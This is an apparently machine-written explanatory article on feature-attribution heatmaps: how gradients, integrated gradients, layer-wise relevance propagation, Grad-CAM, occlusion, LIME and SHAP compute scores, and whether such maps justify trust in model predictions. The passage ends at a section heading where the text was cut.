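# Heatmaps of feature attributions and whether they justify trust in a model's predictions

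## What is a feature-attribution heatmap, and what does it mean to trust a model?

A feature-attribution heatmap is a picture that colours each part of an input according to how much it counted towards one prediction by a machine-learning model. A feature is any part of the input that can receive its own score, such as a pixel or region of a photograph, a value in a table row, a word in a sentence or a letter in a stretch of DNA. Heatmaps for images are usually called saliency maps, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map. From about 2016, researchers promoted heatmaps as a way to help people decide when to trust models too complex to inspect directly, but whether heatmaps can do that is still disputed.

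### Models and local explanations

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will repay or that a photograph shows a dog. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores are close to correct on examples with known answers.

In a small linear model, each weight belongs to one feature, so its effect is easy to see. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. This does not work for a deep network, which passes the input through many layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear rule, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A weight in an early layer affects the score only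 through the later layers, and its effect can vanish when another feature pushes a sum below zero.

Even in a tiny network, it can be hard to tell from the weights how a feature affects the score, and real networks have millions or billions of weights. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a network with a single feature x, whose score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Both of its weights are −1, yet the score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. Different weights can also produce the same function. Changing the inner part to ReLU(2 − 2x) and the outer weight to −½ leaves every score the same.

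A local explanation avoids some of this because it covers only a single prediction, not the model's behaviour in general. It can explain why one applicant got a particular score, but that explanation may not apply to the next applicant. Attribution is one narrow form of local explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish it from explanation more broadly, which also includes comparable past cases, if-then rules and accounts of what would have changed the outcome.

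### A loan score, cell by cell

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, in arbitrary units:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years employed

One applicant has an income of 4, a debt of 2 and 5 years in work, which gives 8 − 6 + 5 = 7. The average applicant has an income of 3, a debt of 1 and 3 years in work, which gives 6 − 3 + 3 = 6. Multiplying each feature's difference from the average by its weight shows where the extra point came from.

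| | Income | Debt | Years employed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | |
| This applicant | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Average applicant | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Contribution | +2 | −3 | +2 | +1 |
| Heatmap | 🟦 | 🟥 | 🟦 | |

The contributions are the attributions, one number per feature, and here they add up to the difference of +1. The three coloured cells are the heatmap. Blue marks a feature that raised the score and red one that lowered it. In a full drawing, the debt cell would be the darkest because its number, 3, is the largest. The heatmap shows less than the numbers do. If the cells were coloured by size alone, all three would look roughly equal in strength, and a reader couldn't tell that debt had moved the score in the opposite direction from the other two features.

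The calculation measures each contribution against a reference input called the baseline, which here is the average applicant. Sundararajan and colleagues include a baseline in their definition of an attribution, because blaming a cause means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. The chapter *Shapley Values* gives the general formula for a linear model, weight × (value − average value), and shows that the contributions always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

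The average is only one possible baseline, though. If the baseline is an imaginary applicant with zero in every column, the same person's contributions are +8, −6 and +5, and income replaces debt as the largest contribution. For images, a common baseline is an all-black picture; Sarpong and Commey also list blurred images and random draws from the training data. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should publish those assumptions with it.

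An attribution also describes only the model. The −3 for debt means that this formula subtracted three points relative to the average. It is not evidence that paying off the debt would make the applicant more likely to repay. That would be a causal claim, which Sarpong and Commey treat as a separate matter that needs its own assumptions about how the data arose.

### Why the same step is not obvious for a non-linear model

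The multiplication in the table "only works because of the linearity of the model", as *Shapley Values* puts it. In a linear model, each feature has one weight, which stays the same whatever the values of that feature and the others. In a deep network, a feature's effect can change with its own value and with the values of other features.

The natural substitute for a weight is the slope, which is how fast the score changes when the feature changes a little. In the one-feature network, the score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2. Since x is the only feature, x must account for the whole change. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so multiplying the slope there by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 0. The slope at the baseline is 1, which gives a contribution of 2, twice the real change.

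Features can also act jointly. Suppose the lender adds a 4-point bonus for applicants who have both an income of at least 4 and at least 5 years in work. The applicant above then scores 11, and the average applicant scores 6. We can get from the average applicant to this one by changing one value at a time. If income changes first, it adds 2 points, and years employed then adds 6 because it triggers the bonus. In the opposite order, years employed adds 2 and income adds 6. Debt takes off 3 either way, and both orders reach the correct total of +5. Lundberg and Lee point out that this dependence on order arises whenever a model is non-linear, and their method averages over all the orders. Other methods follow the slope along a path from baseline to input, or delete parts of the input and measure how the score changes. Each is a reasonable convention for splitting the credit, and nothing in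 the model determines which one to use.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Anyone who has the loan formula can check the coloured cells by arithmetic. A deep network's heatmap can't be checked this way, and *Saliency Maps* calls the lack of a ground truth for explanations the big problem with all methods of this kind. Without a ground truth, it is easy to judge a heatmap by whether it looks sensible, but a sensible-looking heatmap can still be wrong about the model.

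Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the two properties faithfulness and plausibility. (NLP, natural-language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with text.) Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a lender's model had learned to reward debt, a faithful heatmap would colour a large debt blue. A loan officer would find that absurd, but it would reveal the model's fault. A heatmap that coloured the debt red would look plausible and hide the fault.

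Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They also rule out asking people whether a heatmap is faithful. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the heatmap, so the answers can only measure plausibility. Comparing a heatmap with marks that people have drawn on the image to show which parts the model should use also measures only plausibility.

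Faithfulness can only be tested indirectly, for instance by deleting the features with the highest attributions and seeing whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 against expecting a yes-or-no answer. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

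### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

"Trust" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition from research on organisations, in which trust is a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". A person who trusts a model is willing to depend on it when it could be wrong. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) stresses the risk this involves. A loan officer who acts on a credit score trusts it, because the applicant may default. Someone who already knows the answer and looks at the model's output out of curiosity is not trusting the model. Many experiments put their participants in roughly that position.

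Trust is a person's attitude toward a model, while trustworthiness is the model's actual competence and reliability for the task, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues give the example of a user who may trust a model because its interface looks professional, and would go on trusting it if its predictions got worse. They call such trust unwarranted. Warranted trust would fall if someone secretly damaged the model, which suggests testing for it by doing so and checking whether users trust the model less. People tend to misuse a model when they trust it more than its reliability justifies, and to leave a good model unused when they trust it too little.

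The sensible aim is calibrated trust, which is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. Reliability varies from case to case. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no model that is right only half the time overall. If an explanation showed that the model does well on one recognisable group of applicants and badly on the rest, its accuracy would be unchanged, but a user could now rely on it for that group and ignore it elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an explanation succeeds if it makes people distrust a bad model.

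Reliance is what people do with a model's advice, not what they say about it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and distinguish reliance from trust. The distinction matters because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Overreliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Reliance is still hard to observe. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person whose decision matches the advice may have reached it independently.

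Questionnaires are a weak substitute. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), showed 418 people in the UK skin-lesion predictions, each with a saliency map, and asked them to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The participants could hardly distinguish between the three.

### When more trust makes decisions worse

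Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice and is right 80% of the time. Three users each make 100 decisions with it. A user who rejects the advice chooses the other answer.

| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Follows only when the model is right | 80 | 0 | 100 |

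More trust would help a user who never follows the model's advice, but it could only harm one who already follows all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice, because only wrong advice is left to accept. That second user relies on the model less than someone who always follows it, and does better.

How often users follow a model's advice is also not enough to show how well they rely on it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculated the range of decision accuracy possible for a given rate of following advice. In the present example, a user who follows 80 pieces of advice out of 100 may make between 60 and 100 correct decisions, depending on which 20 they reject. If they reject 20 at random, they can expect to make 68 correct decisions.

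If something persuades that last user to accept all of the model's advice, their correct decisions rise from 68 to 80, but they also follow all 20 pieces of wrong advice, up from 16. They have learned nothing about when the model fails, yet an experimenter who measured only accuracy would count whatever persuaded them as a success.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the system's verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with written reasons for each. These displays were not heatmaps, but they were also meant to show what was behind the advice. People made the right decision 61.8% of the time with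 the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest, still less than the 75% they would have reached by always following the advice. With the richest display, they followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, against 67.8% with the plainest) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, against 43.8%), although the second difference was not statistically significant in a comparison across all four displays. This is almost exactly the pattern one would expect if people had simply agreed with the system more.

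A heatmap can improve people's decisions without being faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text model whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap does no good if people take any heatmap as a sign that the model is competent. A claim that heatmaps justify trust in a model's predictions therefore needs separate evidence that the heatmaps are faithful and that people who see them follow the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

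## How are the attribution scores computed?

Gradient methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM work backwards from the score through the network's layers, so they need access to the numbers inside the network. Occlusion, LIME and the general form of SHAP change parts of the input and run the model again, so they need only its outputs. A very small function is enough to compare most of them:

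f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, at the input (2, 3), with the baseline (0, 0)

The score is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there are 6 points to divide between two features. The score is zero if either feature is zero, so none of the points can be attributed to one feature alone.

### Gradients

The gradient of a score is the list of its slopes, one per feature. The slope for feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Deep-learning software computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backward from the output, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. Training uses backpropagation to compute slopes for the weights, and attribution methods continue it to the input to compute slopes for the features.

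Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make heatmaps of images. Close to a given image, they approximate the score for class c by a linear function:

Sᶜ(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here I is the list of pixel values, w is the gradient of Sᶜ at the given image and b is a constant. Sᶜ is the raw class score, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, and using the raw score avoids this. For a colour image, w has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the pixel's attribution is the largest of their absolute values. A single backward pass computes the whole map.

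For x₁ · x₂, the slopes are x₂ and x₁, so the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2). These numbers measure sensitivity, not shares of the 6 points. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) make the same distinction for photographs in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*. The gradient shows what change would make an image more or less like a car, not which parts of the image are evidence for a car. Even in a linear model, the plain gradient ignores a pixel's actual value. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out that a pixel that detects some local pattern therefore gets the same attribution whether or not the pattern is there.

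Gradient × input corrects this by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. In the example, that gives 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 2 × 3 = 6 for x₂. For the loan formula, it gives the contributions measured from a zero baseline.

Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats ReLUs. The ordinary gradient passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) probes trained networks with a DeconvNet, which passes a signal back only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both the input and the signal to be positive. The table applies the three rules to four ReLUs with made-up values.

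| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the forward pass | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Signal arriving on the backward pass | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gradient passes on | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| DeconvNet passes on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps, but they are not gradients of the model's score. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are almost identical for a photograph of a cat and a dog.

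Plain gradient maps are usually speckled, because slopes in a deep network fluctuate over very small distances. Training rewards correct classification and does nothing to keep the slopes smooth. SmoothGrad averages the speckle out:

R̄(x) = (1/N) × [R(x + g₁) + … + R(x + g_N)]

R is any gradient map, each g is a fresh set of random noise, and N is the number of noisy copies. *Saliency Maps* lists the recommended settings as 50 copies and a noise standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. For x₁ · x₂, SmoothGrad still gives (3, 2) on average because the function's slopes already change smoothly.

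### Integrated gradients

The one-feature network in the previous section computes min(x, 1). Its gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient × input gives the feature an attribution of 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. This flattening of the output, called saturation, is common in real networks. Once an input contains enough evidence for a class, slightly more or less of it may not change the class score.

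Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, defines the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels. For min(x, 1) between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the score.

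For x₁ · x₂, the line runs through the points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is x₂ = 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ gets 1.5 × 2 = 3. The slope for x₂ is x₁ = 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 1 × 3 = 3. Each feature therefore gets half of the output of 6. A different baseline could give a different split.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at evenly spaced points. Five points are too few for min(x, 1). They fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the slope is 1 at only the first two, so the attribution comes out as 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so non-linear.

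Exact integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so a user can check whether there are enough points by comparing the computed sum with this difference. The attributions depend only on the function, not on how the network implements it. The two versions of the one-feature network in the previous section have different weights but the same scores, so they get the same integrated gradients.

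### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start with the model's output score, which they call relevance. They divide all of that relevance among the output neuron's inputs in proportion to what each contributed, then repeat the process for the neurons in each earlier layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

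Suppose neuron j receives the value xᵢ from neuron i through a connection with weight wᵢⱼ. The contribution of i is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and the sum of all such contributions, plus a constant called the bias, is zⱼ. The redistribution rule is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j and Rᵢ←ⱼ is the part that goes to neuron i. Adding up the parts that i receives from all the neurons above it gives Rᵢ.

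For example, a neuron might have a relevance of 8, no bias, and two inputs that contribute 6 and −2, for a total of 4. The first input receives 6/4 × 8 = 12 and the second −2/4 × 8 = −4. The second share is negative because that input's contribution has the opposite sign to the total. The shares add up to 8, so the step conserves relevance. If the neuron has a bias, the bias also receives a share, which never reaches a pixel.

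The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, the total is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 60 and −59. Bach and colleagues give two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the size of zⱼ. An ε of 0.1 would halve the shares to 30 and −29.5, but these add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance disappears. The αβ-rule leaks nothing, because it shares out the positive and negative contributions separately:

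Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

The signs ⁺ and ⁻ mark the positive and negative parts. With α = 2 and β = −1, the neuron with contributions of 6 and −2 would pass down 16 and −8 instead of 12 and −4. The total is again 8. Bach and colleagues define their method by the conservation requirement, not by any one formula, and both answers meet that requirement, so someone has to choose which rule to use.

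Layer-wise relevance propagation takes a single backward pass and no baseline image. Sarpong and Commey note that its ε-rule reduces to a simpler method, gradient × input, in a ReLU network without biases. A related method, DeepLIFT, propagates the difference between each neuron's activity and its activity on a reference input. According to Lundberg and Lee, layer-wise relevance propagation is DeepLIFT with every reference activity set to zero.

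Both methods use the network's internal steps, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a counterexample. The basic rule covers only weighted sums, so a product such as x₁ · x₂ needs its own rule, which versions of the method for transformers supply.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Filters in later layers respond to larger and more specific patterns. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus examined, some filters in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces and others to birds' legs.

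Class activation mapping (CAM) applies to networks that end in a particular way. They average each of the last feature maps into one number, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages. Because the order of averaging and summing makes no difference,

Sᶜ = Σₖ wₖᶜ × average(Aᵏ) = average(Σₖ wₖᶜ Aᵏ)

where Aᵏ is feature map k and wₖᶜ is its weight for class c. The grid inside the last bracket is the heatmap, and its average is exactly the class score. Most networks didn't end this way, so a user had to rebuild and retrain them. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, a rebuilt version of a network called VGG-16 misclassified about 3 percentage points more images than the original.

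Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding by calculating the weights from gradients:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Here Lᶜ is the heatmap for class c, yᶜ is the raw score for that class, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the cell of map k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of cells in a map. The weight αₖᶜ is the average slope of yᶜ with respect to the cells of map k.

Suppose the last layer has two 2×2 maps, [[1, 0], [0, 2]] with a weight of 0.5 and [[0, 3], [1, 0]] with a weight of −0.2.

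| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × first map | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.2 × second map | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1 |
| After ReLU | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The heatmap is [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero because those regions probably belong to other objects in the picture, and without this step their maps sometimes spread beyond the target object. Setting them to zero also hides evidence against the class. In the example, the top right corner lowered the sum by 0.6, but it looks the same as a corner that had no effect.

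Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a grid of 14×14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16×16 pixels, and software enlarges the grid to fit the image. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the guided-backpropagation map. This brings out a cat's stripes inside the region that Grad-CAM marks as cat, but the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguished the cat from the dog.

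### Occlusion

The most direct way to test whether part of an input matters is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer changed to "tennis ball".

In the running example, removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value of 0. Removing either x₁ or x₂ takes the score from 6 to 0, so each gets an attribution of 6.

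Occlusion works on any model whose outputs are available, but the model must be run again for each position of the covering patch. A 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224×224 image has 27 × 27 = 729 positions. Covering one part at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If either of two wheels is enough for a network to recognise a car, covering one wheel at a time doesn't change the output, so both wheels get an attribution of zero.

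### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which removes many combinations of parts of the input and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
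2. Make several thousand altered copies with random parts switched off. LIME deletes words and turns superpixels grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which parts are on. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes this total as small as possible:

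Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy z, the list z′ has a 1 for each part that is on and a 0 for each part that is off. f(z) is the model's score for the copy, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight. D is the distance from the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. In practice it caps the number of parts with non-zero coefficients, and the image examples in the paper use a cap of 10.

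For the function x₁ · x₂, the input has only four possible copies, and the score is 6 with both features on and 0 for the other three. If all four copies have equal weight, the best-fitting linear model gives each feature a coefficient of 3. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, both coefficients are 4. As the weight concentrates on the original, both coefficients approach 6, the same as for occlusion. So the choice of σ alone can double the attributions. The fitted model also need not match the score it explains. With equal weights, it predicts 4.5 for the original input, where the true score is 6.

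In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) using 5,000 samples, and about 10 minutes to explain one by an image classifier called Inception. Hardware is much faster now, but LIME still has to run the model thousands of times for one heatmap. It can also only explain a prediction in terms of the parts it divides the input into. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no selection of superpixels could explain.

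### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a game-theoretic way to divide a joint payoff among players. For attributions, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Features are added one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting change in the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

In the running example, if x₁ is added first, the score stays at 0, and adding x₂ then raises it to 6. In the opposite order, x₂ adds 0 and x₁ adds 6, so each feature averages 3. For the loan applicant with the joint bonus in the previous section, the same averaging gives +4 for income, +4 for years employed and −3 for debt, which add up to the difference of +5.

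Grouping together the orders in which the same features come before feature i gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and d is the number of features. The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that set. v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in score when i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is ½ for both possible sets, which gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3.

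Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) defines v(S) as the model's average output given the known values of the features in S. They require attributions to have three properties. Added to a fixed starting value, the attributions must equal the model's score (local accuracy). A missing feature must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall (consistency). Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof takes v as given, though, and Sarpong and Commey stress that there are several reasonable ways to define the score of an input with missing features.

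An exact calculation needs v for every subset, which is 2ᵈ values. That is 1,024 for 10 features and just over a million for 20, about the limit of what is feasible. Several versions of SHAP reduce the work:

- Sampling draws random orders and averages over those. To halve the typical error, it needs four times as many orders.
- Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to altered copies as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The weight of a copy with s of d features present is (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With four features, this gives 0.25 to copies with one or three features and 0.125 to copies with two. The weight is infinite for the empty and complete copies, which forces the fitted model to match the score at both. For x₁ · x₂ the coefficients must then add up to 6, and by symmetry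 each is 3.
- TreeSHAP gives exact values for models built from decision trees. Its running time grows as T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 1.2 million basic steps, however many features there are.
- Deep SHAP passes approximate Shapley values backwards through a neural network with DeepLIFT's rules, so unlike Kernel SHAP it needs access to the inside of the network.

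### Why only some attributions add up to the score

For x₁ · x₂ at the input (2, 3), the score is 6, but gradient × input and occlusion both attribute 6 to each feature, for a total of 12. Both methods change one feature while the other stays at its full value. Removing either feature reduces the product to zero, so both get full credit for the same 6 points. With a product of three features, the attributions would total three times the score.

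Shapley values and integrated gradients both divide the total change in the model's score between the baseline x′ and the input x, f(x) − f(x′), among the features. For Shapley values, the features change from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. In any one order, the changes in score add up to f(x) − f(x′) because each step starts where the last one ended, so the average over orders has the same total. For integrated gradients, all the features change together in infinitely many tiny steps, and the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees the same total.

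The two methods give the same attributions for x₁ · x₂, but not for every function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line between the two points, x₁ is the smaller value, so only changes in x₁ affect the score, and integrated gradients attributes the full change of 1 to it. Shapley values give ½ to each feature, because the score stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values. Both sets of attributions add up to the score, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

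| Method | Attributions for x₁ · x₂ | Total | Needs | Cost of one heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2 | 5 | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Gradient × input | 6, 6 | 12 | Gradients | One backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | 3, 2 | 5 | Gradients | About 50 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3 | 6 | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 3, 3 (with a rule for products) | 6 | All weights and activities | About one backward pass |
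| Grad-CAM | Not applicable | – | Feature maps and their gradients | Part of one backward pass |
| Occlusion | 6, 6 | 12 | Outputs | One run per position |
| LIME | Between 3, 3 and 6, 6 | 6 to 12 | Outputs | Thousands of runs |
| Kernel SHAP | 3, 3 | 6 | Outputs | Up to 2ᵈ runs, fewer with sampling |

### Methods for transformers

Most of these methods are still in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) benchmarks 13 attribution methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, and methods based on class activation maps and perturbation. It also includes attention-based methods because many image models and nearly all language models are now transformers.

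A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or square patches of an image. In each attention layer, every token collects information from the others as a weighted average, with weights that the softmax function computes from raw scores. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that attributions taken directly from these weights are the same whichever class one wants to explain, and that they leave out the rest of the network. Attention rollout, which combines the weights from all the layers, has the same problem and produces checkerboard patterns on images.

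In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced unreliable gradient attributions in transformers mainly to the attention layers and to LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's values to a standard size. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation by treating the attention weights as constants, so no relevance flowed back through the calculation that produced them.

Achtibat and colleagues include that calculation. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input, so it contains many small products like x₁ · x₂. Their rule gives each factor half of the relevance, which is also the Shapley answer for a zero baseline. For the softmax, their rule is

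Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where xᵢ is the i-th input to the softmax, sᵢ is the matching output and R′ is the relevance that arrives from above. Some relevance stays behind as a bias, because a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. Relevance passes through LayerNorm unchanged. The more obvious approach, a linear approximation at the actual input, would lose about 99% of it there. The whole calculation costs little more than one backward pass.

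Later work has filled gaps in these rules. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions failed to conserve relevance because they ignored positional encoding, which represents each token's position in a transformer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need to derive new rules for every architecture by running relevance propagation on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records for backpropagation.

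A model's architecture still limits which methods a user can choose. *HiLRP* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps on four recent image models. The maps were coherent on three but almost uniform on the fourth, EfficientViT-B2. Adjusting the settings can't fix this, because the problem comes from the model's form of attention, which leaves no final grid of features for Grad-CAM to weight.

*DAVE* (2026) decomposes a vision transformer's gradient to suppress artefacts from the patches and attention layers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns the scores by optimisation instead of deriving them from a formula. It was designed for language models, but the paper also tests it on a photograph of a dog and a cat, divided into 196 patches. The aim is to rank the patches so that the top ones preserve the model's preference for "basenji" over "Siamese cat" when blocks of average colour replace the rest.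 The learned scores did well on this measure, but the method optimises the same measure, so the result shows only that the optimisation works on a vision transformer.

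## How do the scores become a picture for images, tables and sequences?

An attribution method produces an array of numbers, which software then turns into colours. For a photograph, the array has a separate score for the red, green and blue value of each pixel, so a 224×224 image has 150,528 scores (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, 2017). The formulas in the previous section don't determine how to colour them. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found this step "surprisingly nuanced" and warned that it can greatly change the impression a map gives.

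### Merging channels and dropping signs

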